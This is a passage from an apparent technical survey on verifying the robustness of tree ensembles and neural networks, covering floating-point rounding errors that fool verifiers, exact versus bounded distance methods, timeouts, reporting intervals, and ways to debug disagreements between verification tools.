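2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the darkened image's region where the original class has almost the smallest lead.
3. Make tiny random changes to that point, within the region, until the deployed network predicts another class.

The experiment covered 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10 and five ways of running the networks in PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10. Of these 82, 32 used the fastest method of computing the image filters, which also has the largest rounding errors.

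Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the point where the verdict changes, so their result does not mean that a quarter of ordinary "stable" verdicts are wrong. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images stable but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds gave it an accidental safety margin, but Jia and Rinard could still make it return a wrong verdict by designing a network for that purpose.

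Zombori and colleagues designed a network to make MIPVerify return wrong results. The network's central unit adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω and an ordinary number. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 is 0, because 2020 is too small to change the huge number. Adding 10^20 and −10^20 first gives the correct result, 2020.

They tried 500 values of another parameter with each of 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70, 8,500 settings in total. A counterexample existed in every case, but MIPVerify reported none, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK. When they hid the huge number by spreading it over 20 or 50 layers, MIPVerify still missed the counterexample for every setting with ω above 2^54. At 2^54, it missed the counterexample for between 92% and 99% of the networks with all three solvers.

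### What carries over to trees

The random changes in Jia and Rinard's third step would not work on a tree ensemble. A neural network's rounding errors vary with every tiny change in the input, but in a tree ensemble, all inputs that reach the same leaves produce exactly the same sum if the program adds in a fixed order.

Their proof that arbitrarily small leads exist does not apply either, because it requires a continuous network, and a tree ensemble has only finitely many possible scores. If the absolute value of every possible lead is larger than the rounding error, rounding in the sum cannot change any verdict.

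An attacker could look for a sample whose region ends right at a threshold. Rounding then determines which branch the verifier considers, and the score can jump by the full difference between two leaves. Tree ensembles are more vulnerable to this than neural networks, where a tiny input error normally causes only a small change in the output.

The trick with huge numbers also works in models designed to deceive. Suppose tree 1 always returns 10^20, tree 2 returns +1 or −1, and tree 3 always returns −10^20. A verifier that adds them in this order gets 0 for every input and reports every sample as stable, but a program that adds tree 2 last gets +1 or −1, so its prediction can change. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such leaf values, and the summation rule would flag them because B · u · S is about 67,000.

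Rounding error is also easier to bound for a tree ensemble than for a deep neural network, because the ensemble's score is a single sum and one bound covers it. *TAO* bounds the error of each operation in a neural network separately, because propagating the bounds through a deep network is impractical.

### Remedies and their costs

Outward rounding makes range calculations safe by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. PyRAT does this for neural networks, but only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time. The extra work should be modest for trees, which only need additions. The main drawback is that the verifier cannot decide samples whose lead is smaller than the gap between the limits, including exact ties. To cover a deployed program that adds in another order, the verifier must also widen the limits by that program's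 rounding error.

Rounding the leaf values can eliminate summation errors. Jia and Rinard suggest a similar approach for neural networks, in which all weights and intermediate results are multiples of fixed steps. If every leaf value and the constant are multiples of 2⁻²⁰ (about 10⁻⁶) and S stays below 16, a 32-bit sum is exact in any order. For the model with 100 trees and S = 10, this rounding changes the score by at most about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵.

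Because this is a new model, the developer has to deploy it and measure its accuracy again. Storing integers, as Silva's files do, does not prevent rounding by itself, because normalisation turns counts of 1 and 2 into 1/3 and 2/3, which have to be rounded.

Moving thresholds to adjacent 32-bit numbers solves the comparison problem without changing the deployed model. For the rule x ≤ k, the converter should use the largest 32-bit number that does not exceed k. If k = 0.1, the converted threshold is about 0.0999999940, and a 32-bit input of 0.1 goes to the right branch, as it does in scikit-learn. The usual conversion rounds k to the nearest 32-bit number, about 0.1000000015, which sends the same input to the left branch.

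If callers supply 64-bit numbers that the library rounds, the verifier should round the exact ends of the region in the same way. If callers can supply only 32-bit numbers, the verifier should use the smallest and largest 32-bit numbers inside the region. In both cases, the result holds only for programs that use 32-bit inputs.

For features that take only whole numbers, the converter can make a simpler change and replace every threshold with the midpoint between the two whole numbers it separates. The rule x ≤ 99 becomes x ≤ 99.5, and x < 99 becomes x < 98.5. Every whole-number input follows the same branches as before, and no threshold lies near the end of a closed region with a whole-number ε. The resulting verdicts do not apply to fractional inputs.

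A safety margin on ε is the easiest remedy to add to an existing tool. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a neural network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness at 0.09999, because the solver's errors have no known limit. The warning also applies to a tree verifier that uses such a solver, but if the verifier is otherwise sound, a margin covers the rounding of inputs, thresholds and region endpoints. For values up to 1, one 32-bit rounding moves a number by at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, so a margin of 10⁻⁶ is ample. Errors in the sum need a separate margin on the score.

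The margin on ε can change many verdicts when thresholds are values from the data. Suppose an XGBoost node tests x < 0.6, the sample is 0.7 and ε is 0.1. In exact arithmetic, the closed region starts at 0.6 and does not reach the left branch. Any margin extends the region into that branch, and the verdict may change from stable to unstable. To measure this effect, the investigator can run the tool once with a slightly larger ε and once with a slightly smaller one. Only samples whose verdict differs between the two runs depend on how the tools round the ends of the region.

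## Exact answers, bounds and timeouts

Two tools can check the same model with the same arithmetic and still report different numbers, because their algorithms give different kinds of answer. Some return a verdict for a fixed radius, some compute the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, and others give only a bound on that distance. Any of them may time out.

A model with one feature and three trees is enough to show how they work:

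- Tree A returns −0.3 if x ≤ 99 and +0.5 otherwise.
- Tree B returns +0.5 if x ≤ 101 and −0.3 otherwise.
- Tree C returns 0 if 96 < x ≤ 106 and −0.6 otherwise.

The model predicts class 1 when the sum is positive. The sample is x = 100. Each row of the table includes the upper end of its range.

| x | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum | Distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 96 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 4 |
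| 96 to 99 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | 1 |
| 99 to 101 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 101 to 106 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | just over 1 |
| above 106 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | just over 6 |

The nearest counterexample is x = 96, at a distance of 4.

### Splitting the region

VoTE and Silva decide whether a sample is stable at a given radius. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe VoTE's procedure, and Silva's is similar:

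1. Add up the trees' lowest and highest leaf values in the region to get a range for the score.
2. If every score in the range gives the original class, report the region as stable. If none does, report it as not stable.
3. Otherwise, choose a tree and split the region along its leaf boxes. Inside each piece, that tree returns a single value.
4. Repeat the procedure on each piece with the remaining trees.

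With ε = 3, x can range from 97 to 103. Trees A and B can each return −0.3 or +0.5, and tree C returns 0, so the score lies between −0.6 and 1.0. This range is too wide to decide the sample. The lower bound is also too pessimistic, because a score of −0.6 would require x to be both at most 99 for tree A and above 101 for tree B.

Splitting along tree A removes the impossible combination. From 97 to 99 the score is 0.2, and from 99 to 103 it lies between 0.2 and 1.0. The score is positive in both pieces, so the sample is stable at ε = 3.

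Splitting on every tree gives the exact score in each piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of trees. If the run times out, the user gets no verdict and no estimate of how close the sample is to a counterexample.

SMT solvers give the same kind of answer. In the formula that Kumar passes to the solver, each tree is a nested if-then-else expression.

### Minimising the distance

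The method of Kantchelian and colleagues needs no fixed radius, because it searches for the nearest counterexample directly. It turns the model into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example, the variables p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ equal 1 if x is at most 96, 99, 101 and 106 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Each leaf also has a variable, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The program contains these constraints:

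- p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄, because any x that is at most 96 is also at most 99, and so on.
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1, and the chosen leaf must match the comparisons on its path.
- The values of the chosen leaves must add up to a score in the other class, here 0 or less.

The solver minimises the distance, which depends only on the row of the table that x falls into:

distance = 3p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − 5p₄ + 6.

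For x = 96, all four variables are 1 and the distance is 4. With several features, each has its own expression, and under the L∞ norm the solver minimises a variable b that must be at least as large as every expression.

Solvers usually begin by allowing fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. Here, p₁ = ⅓ with the other three variables at 1 gives a distance of 2. This solution places x one third in the first row and two thirds in the second, which makes the average score exactly 0. No real input can be split this way, but the solution proves that no counterexample is closer than 2. The solver then tries p₁ = 1, which gives a distance of 4, and p₁ = 0, which gives no counterexample closer than 6. The exact distance is therefore 4, apart from the solver tolerances described in the previous section.

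A solver that stops early can still give upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterexample. The upper bound is the distance to the closest counterexample found so far, and the lower bound comes from the part of the search already completed. Reporting the upper bound as the exact distance may overstate the model's robustness.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees to resist changes to a few pixels. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they gave it a good starting solution and reported the best counterexample it found within an hour. They marked these results as best-effort in their chart.

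The hardened model appeared more robust than all its competitors under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, but closer counterexamples than the ones found may exist. It was found to be less robust than the original boosted model under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. That conclusion is safer, because a closer counterexample would only make the hardened model look worse.

A method's name does not show whether its distances are exact. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this mixed-integer method the strongest "attack", although it finds the exact minimum distance or proves that no counterexample exists. Most other attacks give only upper bounds on that distance.

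### Grouping trees for a fast lower bound

Chen and colleagues' method quickly computes a radius within which no counterexample exists. It treats each leaf that inputs in the region can reach as a point in a graph and connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other, and a clique with one leaf from each tree is a combination that some input may reach.

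Every such candidate is possible. Chen and colleagues prove that if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share at least one point. On each feature, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit belong either to the same box or to two boxes that overlap. The first limit is therefore below the second, and the values between them are within every box's range for that feature.

Checking all cliques would give the exact answer but can take exponential time. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d, so it is polynomial when the number of features is small and fixed. For a single tree, computing the exact distance takes linear time.

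For larger models, Chen and colleagues start by adding up the worst leaf value from each tree, as VoTE does. In the example, this sum is −0.6 once ε exceeds 1, so the method can guarantee stability only up to a distance of 1. They then merge small groups of trees and keep only the leaf combinations that overlap. Merging trees A and B removes the impossible pair and raises their lowest sum to 0.2. The method can now prove stability for every radius below 4, where tree C's −0.6 leaf becomes reachable.

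Each further round merges the groups into larger ones and can only improve the bound. The user chooses the group size and the number of rounds. An optional calculation checks whether combinations from neighbouring groups overlap, which tightens the bound but takes longer.

Chen and colleagues use a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius they can prove. Each step halves the range of possible radii, so the final range is 1/1,024 of the original. If the search started with a range of 0 to 1, the result could be up to about 0.001 too low. An error of that size would matter for a dataset such as webspam, where the mean distance is below 0.001, so they presumably started with a narrower range there.

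Some tools report an attack whenever they cannot prove a sample stable. Calzavara and colleagues warn that incomplete verifiers can wrongly report attacks on secure inputs. An investigator should treat these results as unknown unless the tool also returns a counterexample that works.

### Following the most promising combination

Veritas uses the same leaf boxes but adds one tree at a time. To find the lowest score in a region, it chooses a leaf from the first tree, then a compatible leaf from the second, and so on. For each partial choice, it estimates the final score by adding the lowest compatible leaf value from each remaining tree to the sum of the leaves already chosen. It then extends whichever partial choice has the lowest estimate.

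In the example with ε = 3, the initial estimate is −0.6. Choosing tree A's −0.3 leaf rules out tree B's −0.3 leaf, which raises the estimate to 0.2. Choosing tree A's +0.5 leaf also gives 0.2. Both estimates are positive, so the sample is stable, and Veritas can stop without completing either combination.

The estimate for a partial combination is never higher than the score of any combination that completes it, so the lowest estimate is a lower bound on the minimum score whenever the user stops the search. Completed combinations provide concrete inputs and an upper bound. The two bounds move closer together over time and eventually meet.

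Veritas can give less weight to the estimated part of the score to find concrete inputs sooner. Devos and colleagues state that with a weight of 0.5, the true maximum is at most twice the score found. This bound requires nonnegative partial sums, but boosted models often have negative ones. For such models, the safe upper bound is the highest value among the unweighted estimates for the remaining partial choices and the scores already found.

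Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 5, trained on MNIST. They ran 1,260 binary searches of ten steps each and gave each tool 10 seconds per step. Veritas guaranteed a larger distance in 15.5% of the searches and the same distance in the rest. Both tools' distances were valid lower bounds, even where they differed. Veritas also proved its distance optimal in 99% of cases by finding a counterexample just beyond it.

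### Different distances for the same model

For the three-tree model, the methods can return all of these distances for the sample x = 100:

| Method | Distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| clique method without merging | 1 | no counterexample is closer |
| integer program with fractions allowed | 2 | no counterexample is closer |
| clique method after merging A and B | 4 | no counterexample is closer |
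| full integer program | 4 | the nearest counterexample is here |
| attack that searches only upwards | just over 6 | a counterexample exists here |

All five are correct. But at ε = 5, a user who takes the attack's result to be the true distance would wrongly call the sample stable.

The same pattern appears in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. They scaled the features to the range from 0 to 1 and measured L∞ distances for boosted models. The attack in their comparison needs only the model's predicted classes and does not use the structure of the trees. These are some of the mean distances for models with ordinary training:

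| Dataset | Fractions allowed | Clique method | Exact | Attack | Samples in the first and third columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 500 |
| diabetes | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 500 |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 only | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 500 |
| webspam | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 500 |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 50 |
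| HIGGS | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 50 |

For the digits 2 and 6, the clique method gives about 12 brightness levels, the exact method about 15 and the attack about 39. If three papers each reported a different one of these numbers as the model's "robustness", a reader might suspect a bug. On webspam, the attack's mean is about 35 times the exact mean.

Chen and colleagues averaged the clique and attack results over 500 samples but used only 50 for the slowest exact runs. On the HIGGS dataset, the exact method took 68 minutes per sample and the clique method took 1.29 seconds. At that rate, the exact method would have needed about 24 days of computing time for 500 samples.

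Chen and colleagues report that the clique bound on all MNIST digits is 1.00 times the exact distance, but the two means behind this ratio cover different numbers of samples. If the standard deviation of the distances is half their mean, an average over the smaller sample of 50 will typically be off by about 7%. Comparing both methods on the same 50 samples would remove most of this uncertainty.

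No fixed factor converts one kind of distance into another. For the digits 2 and 6, the clique bound was 81% of the exact mean with ordinary training and 98% with robust training. For covtype, a dataset of forest types, robust training lowered this share from 79% to 70%. The bound also depends on the settings. Checking neighbouring groups raised it from 0.046 to 0.050 for the digits 2 and 6, but increased the time per sample from 0.6 to 2.4 seconds.

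Percentages at a fixed radius can also be lower or upper bounds. Chen and colleagues proved that a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees is robust on at least 78% of test images at ε = 0.2. The true share may be higher, because the clique method fails to prove some robust samples. An attack gives an upper bound on that share.

### What a time limit does to the result

In their comparison of Silva and VoTE (ε = 1, 60 seconds per image), Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also ran VoTE on 32 processor cores. The table shows how many images each run left undecided.

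| Model | Silva, 1 core | VoTE, 1 core | VoTE, 32 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest, 50 trees, depth 5 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 33 | 20 | 36 |
| forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 91 | 84 | 95 |
| boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 73 | 68 | 79 |

VoTE left fewer images undecided than Silva when it ran on a single core, but more when it ran on 32. For the forest with 50 trees of depth 10, the parallel run finished in 249 seconds instead of 4,101 but left 16 more images undecided. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani believe the cores interfered with each other. Cores that share memory can slow each other down, so an image that takes 55 seconds to verify on its own may exceed the time limit when the other 31 cores are busy.

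With about 10,000 test images, these timeouts amount to less than one percentage point, which is still enough to change the decimal in a published figure. The share can be much larger for bigger models or shorter time limits. A faster processor can also change the result, even with the same software, model and samples.

Changing the order of the trees in VoTE's model file can have a similar effect. In the three-tree model with ε = 3, starting with tree A decides the sample after one split, while starting with tree C makes no progress because the whole region lies in one of its leaf boxes. In a large ensemble, an early split on an unhelpful tree can add a lot of computation, because the program must repeat the later splits in every piece.

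Some tools run out of memory before they run out of time. On the forest with 50 trees of depth 10, Silva used about 51 GB of memory and VoTE used 0.13 GB. The computers in this experiment had up to 384 GB, but on a laptop with 16 GB, Silva would probably have failed on some images that it solved here. A log should therefore record whether time or memory caused each unknown verdict.

The total running time also depends on the time limit. VoTE's 84 timeouts on the forest with 75 trees account for 5,040 of its 7,860 seconds on one core. Doubling the limit could add as much as 5,040 seconds without deciding any more images.

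Limiting a tool's number of splits instead of its running time would make its "unknown" verdicts reproducible on any machine. Different tools would still not be comparable, because a split in VoTE and a step in an integer solver involve different amounts of work.

### Which models take longest

How hard a model is to verify depends on how it was trained. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* used the mixed-integer method with SCIP, an open-source solver, to verify models from eight training methods on six datasets. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest models took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

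Ordinary forests took about ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted models. Groot and Robust RF, two kinds of forest trained for robustness, were as slow as ordinary forests, although they were among the most robust models. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method may not explain all of these differences.

A time limit can make the more robust of two models appear less robust. Suppose a forest is robust on 90% of samples and a boosted model on 85%. The verifier decides every sample for the boosted model but times out on 8% of samples for the forest, all of which are robust. If timeouts count as failures, the forest scores 82% and the boosted model 85%.

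Developers can also train models that are easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues require that if two trees use the same feature, their thresholds for it differ by more than 2ε. No permitted change can then move that feature across the thresholds of both trees, so attacks on separate trees cannot interfere with each other.

Trees A and B violate this condition at ε = 3 because their thresholds, 99 and 101, are 2 apart. x must fall to change tree A's output and rise to change tree B's. For voting ensembles that meet the condition, the verifier finds the smallest change that flips each tree's vote, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether enough of them fit within the permitted total to change the majority.

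The running time of this check grows only slightly faster than the size of the model, so timeouts are not a concern. However, the method needs a special training algorithm and reduces accuracy somewhat. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in their ordinary scikit-learn forests violated the condition it requires, so it does not help with existing models.

Recent tools also handle fairly large models for a different problem, sensitivity. They search the whole input space for two inputs that differ only in chosen features but get clearly different predictions. Kumar mentions a framework that combines mixed-integer programming with SMT solving and handles models with 800 trees.

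In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions of the input space where such a pair exists. They tested their tool, XCount, on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees and report that it was about ten times faster than the alternatives. XCount returns an approximate count, which is within a chosen error of the true count with a chosen probability. Two correct runs can therefore give different counts, and neither count can be compared with a robustness percentage for test samples.

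### Reporting an interval

An interval makes the unknown verdicts visible. Suppose two tools check the same 10,000 samples:

| | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | Share robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 90.0–91.0% |
| Tool B | 9,040 | 930 | 30 | 90.4–90.7% |

The lower end counts every unknown sample as not robust, and the upper end counts every one as robust. If both tools are correct, the true share lies in both intervals, so it is between 90.4% and 90.7%.

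If each result is reduced to a single percentage, the order of the tools can depend on how unknown samples are counted. If they count as not robust, tool A reports 90.0% and tool B 90.4%. If they are excluded, tool A reports 9,000 out of 9,900, or 90.9%, and tool B reports 9,040 out of 9,970, or 90.7%. Excluding them is also risky because they are the hard samples and may not resemble the rest.

The interval does not include sampling error, which is typically about 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 samples and a share near 90%.

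Tools that return distances can produce the same kind of interval. A sample is stable at ε if its guaranteed distance is larger than ε, and not stable if the tool has found a counterexample within distance ε. All other samples are unknown. An investigator can also combine tools, for example by running the clique method and an attack on every sample, then the slow exact method only on those still unknown. For mean distances, the report should give the mean lower bound and the mean upper bound.

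If two tools' intervals for the same samples do not overlap, the tools contradict each other on at least one sample. Suppose tool A had reported 9,100 samples as robust. Tool B found 930 that are not robust, which leaves at most 9,070 that are, so the tools would disagree on at least 30.

Like equal totals, overlapping intervals can hide contradictions. The following breakdown gives exactly the totals in the example:

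| | B: robust | B: not robust | B: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: robust | 8,950 | 50 | 0 |
| A: not robust | 50 | 850 | 0 |
| A: unknown | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The tools' results contradict each other on 100 samples, although tool B's interval lies entirely inside tool A's. The same totals could also occur with no contradictions, or with contradictions on as many as 1,830 samples.

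## Finding the cause when two tools disagree

Suppose two verifiers check the same 1,000 samples, and tool A reports 621 as stable while tool B reports 637. The investigator first has to compare the verdicts sample by sample, because the difference of 16 between the totals does not show how many verdicts conflict.

### Cross-tabulating the verdicts

The following table counts the samples for each pair of verdicts:

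| | B: stable | B: not stable | B: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stable | 612 | 0 | 9 |
| A: not stable | 14 | 331 | 6 |
| A: unknown | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The tools agree on 943 samples and contradict each other on 14. For the other 43, at least one verdict is missing. The contradictions account for 14 of the gap of 16. The other 2 come from the missing verdicts, because B proved 11 samples stable that A did not decide, and A proved 9 stable that B did not decide.

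When a tool returns no verdict, it needs more time or memory, not debugging. The script that collects the results must not count a timeout as "not stable", or it will report false contradictions between the tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) records timeouts, memory failures, unknown results and errors separately, which is a good model for a log.

Default settings can also cause differences. According to the copy of Silva's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Silva stops after 1 second per sample unless the user sets another limit. The default radius is 0, so a user who forgets to set it will see every sample reported as stable.

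The pattern of the contradictions often suggests a cause:

- If they all go in one direction, as here, B may be using a smaller region than A.
- If they go in both directions, the tools may be evaluating different functions, such as voting and averaging.
- If they occur only on misclassified samples, one tool is probably checking robustness and the other stability.
- If they go in one direction for class 1 and in the other for class 0, one model probably has the wrong constant. A constant that is too high makes class 1 look too stable and class 0 too unstable.

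### Replaying a counterexample

In a contradiction, one tool claims that a counterexample exists. The investigator can test this claim in three steps:

1. Choose a point inside the counterexample's box.
2. Check that the point lies in the agreed perturbation region.
3. Run the point and the original sample through the training library and compare their classes.

If the class changes, the tool that reported stability gave the wrong answer to the agreed question. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses the same rule to decide which of two neural network verifiers is faulty.

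If replaying the counterexample does not change the predicted class, the counterexample is false. This does not confirm the "stable" verdict, because another point could still make the sample unstable.

False counterexamples can be common. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested CBMC, a verifier for C programs, on 912 problems with known answers. CBMC reported 426 of them as unsafe, and 121 of those reports were wrong.

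The midpoint of the box is usually the safest choice because it is away from the thresholds. The investigator should first cut the box down to the agreed region, since a leaf box can extend far beyond it. If a feature takes only whole numbers, the chosen value must be whole.

Rounding a counterexample when writing it to a file can move it across a threshold. Suppose an XGBoost node sends x < 99 to the left and the counterexample has x = 98.9999924, the nearest 32-bit number below 99. If the file keeps six significant digits, it stores 99, which the node sends to the right, so the replay wrongly rejects the counterexample.

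Saving can also make a false counterexample look real. Suppose the library sends x ≤ 99 to the left and the region is open at 99. If saving changes a value just above 99 to exactly 99, the point goes left and seems to confirm the tool's claim, although it is no longer in the region. The investigator should therefore read the file back and check that the point is still in the region before the replay.

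The library should also run with the same version, number format and thread settings as the application. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that even a verifier with a soundness proof may not cover every output a neural network produces in deployment.

### Tolerances in a replay

Accepting points slightly outside the region changes the verification question. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, used to allow such a tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that two opposite verdicts could then both count as correct, because a counterexample might exist only in the enlarged region.

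The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers ignore any output the tool supplies and recompute it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs trained models. If the recomputed output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use its result to penalise a tool that claimed the opposite.

A similar third category would be useful for tree ensembles. If the class changes but the scores differ by less than the rounding error, the investigator should record the replay as borderline.

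### Which part of the tool to suspect

After a failed replay, the suspect is the tool that reported the counterexample:

- If the point lies outside the agreed region, the tool used a larger radius, different units or different limits.
- If the library gives two classes the same top score, the tool probably has a different tie rule.
- If the tool's scores at that point differ from the library's, the converted model is wrong, or rounding is the cause if the difference is tiny.
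- If the scores match but the classes differ and there is no tie, the tool uses another decision threshold or voting rule.

After a successful replay, the error is probably in the tool that reported stability. The investigator should evaluate that tool's copy of the model at the counterexample. If the copy gives the original class, the error comes from the conversion, the tie rule or rounding. If it gives the changed class, the tool either left the point out of the region it checked or has a bug in its search.

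### When a tool returns only a verdict

Some tools produce a counterexample only on request. Silva writes one box for each unstable sample if the user names an output file with the option `--counterexamples`. According to VoTE's documentation on GitHub, its core program passes sets of inputs that share the same output to a separate property checker. Users can write their own checker in Python and have it save the first set that violates the property.

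If a tool has no such option but accepts any box as its region, the investigator can find the counterexample by halving the region:

1. Split the region in two at a threshold.
2. Run the tool on both parts, always comparing with the class of the original sample.
3. Keep a part that the tool reports as not stable, and repeat until no threshold remains inside it.

Any point in the remaining part should then be a counterexample. If a feature has three thresholds inside the region, they divide its range there into four intervals, so it needs only two splits.

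VNN-COMP requires a tool that claims a violation to supply a counterexample. It deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. Requiring a counterexample is sensible for a competition, but a tool that supplies none may still be right. The 2026 table of incorrect results also includes missing counterexamples, so the 955 entries for the tool Agate may not all be wrong verdicts. An investigator should record wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples separately.

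### Shrinking the case

A contradiction on a model with 100 trees is hard to examine by hand. Software developers often use delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing input as long as the failure persists. For a tree ensemble, the investigator keeps one sample and proceeds as follows:

1. Remove half of the trees and run both tools again.
2. If the contradiction persists, continue with the smaller model. Otherwise, restore those trees and try the other half, then smaller groups.
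3. When every remaining tree is necessary, remove features. To remove one, replace each node that tests it with the branch that the counterexample takes.

Removing trees can change the class predicted for the sample, so the library must predict it again after every step. Replacing a tree with the constant it returns at the counterexample often helps, because the score there stays the same. Each smaller model should go through the same converters as the original, or the investigator may accidentally remove a conversion error.

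Elsaleh and Katz do something similar with neural networks. Many networks use ReLU, a function that returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Their program, DelBugV, replaces each ReLU in a layer with whichever of these two rules applies at the counterexample, and then merges layers. It also merges pairs of neurons.

In tests on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, DelBugV reduced the networks by 96.8% on average. One network shrank from 1,306 neurons to 11. Eleven of the 13 cases came from a single family of aircraft collision avoidance networks, so the average may not hold for other networks.

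During this process, the faulty tool may start to give the right answer on a smaller model while the other tool begins to fail, so the two still disagree but for a different reason. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers to reduce the risk. Replaying the counterexample after every step is a more direct safeguard.

### Checking every cell by hand

Once the case is small, the investigator can list every combination of branches. Suppose three features remain, with 2, 1 and 3 thresholds inside the region. The thresholds divide the features into 3, 2 and 4 intervals, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 cells, and testing one point in each cell is enough to cover the region.

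If the cause may lie on a boundary, the thresholds need testing too. The first feature, with 3 intervals and 2 thresholds, then has 5 values to test, and the other two features have 3 and 7. This makes 5 × 3 × 7 = 105 points, of which 81 lie on at least one threshold. A threshold exactly at the end of a closed region adds a value to test but no interval.

A spreadsheet with one row per point and one column per tree is enough to check the disputed result. The investigator looks up each leaf value in the original model, adds the values exactly and marks the rows where the class changes. If the class changes in no row, the sample is stable and the tool that reported a counterexample is wrong.

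This only works after shrinking. Ten features with three thresholds each would give 4¹⁰ cells, or more than a million.

### Tests that need only one tool

Some errors make a verifier contradict itself. The following tests can reveal them without a second tool:

- **Increase ε.** An unstable sample must never become stable. If it does, replaying the counterexample from the smaller region shows which verdict is wrong.
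- **Reorder the trees.** This may change "stable" to "unknown", because the order affects the running time, but not to "not stable", unless rounding can explain it.
- **Split the region.** The whole region is stable exactly when every part is stable. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani rely on the same principle when they run VoTE on separate parts in parallel.
- **Multiply all leaf values and the constant by 1,024.** If the class depends only on the sign of the score, no prediction changes. Multiplying by a power of two also adds no rounding error in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If the verdict changes, a fixed solver tolerance is the likely cause.

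Splitting a region can leave a gap if the tool treats the region's limits as open. For example, if the investigator splits the range from 99 to 101 at 100, the tool never checks 100 itself. Overlapping parts, such as 99 to 100.25 and 100 to 101, avoid this gap.

A verifier that consistently analyses the wrong model or region will pass all four tests, so the investigator needs cases with known answers to detect such errors.

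One way to create such a case is to add a tree that returns −10 inside a tiny box in the perturbation region and 0 everywhere else. If the sample is in class 1 and the other trees never add up to 10 or more, the sample is certainly unstable. Larger test cases can come from Calzavara and colleagues' voting ensembles, whose thresholds are far enough apart for a fast exact check.

### Differential testing of verifiers

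Differential testing gives the same input to several programs and checks whether their outputs differ. Studies of neural network verifiers have found bugs this way, but nobody appears to have published a systematic study of tree ensemble verifiers.

In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) started with one network that recognises handwritten digits and a robustness property. They repeatedly changed either the network, for example by shuffling weights or switching neurons, or a number in the property, such as raising ε from 0.1 to 0.15. They then ran three verifiers, Marabou, ERAN and Neurify, and looked for inconsistent answers. A round took 39.6 seconds on average.

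Xie and Zhang found five bugs: two in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. Developers had confirmed the two in ERAN and fixed one of them. Xie and Zhang also count crashes as bugs, so the total does not show how many verdicts were wrong.

One rule treats a verifier as faulty if it disagrees with all the others. This is risky because ERAN is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true property without being faulty, and because a majority can also be wrong.

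*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to have known counterexamples. The training makes each network misclassify chosen points but resist attacks elsewhere in the region, so that verifiers can't easily find the counterexamples. The benchmark contains 206 of these counterexamples across 26 networks. A verifier that reports any of these cases as robust is wrong, even if all the others agree with it.

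The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In three of the settings, Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 cases. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same library, which always treated two settings of a network layer as equal. VNN-COMP later included cases of this kind, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

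In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 cases that should all be robust. For some, they set ε to 0.999 times the calculated distance to the nearest counterexample. Several verifiers still reported counterexamples, which Troxell and colleagues attribute mainly to numerical tolerances.

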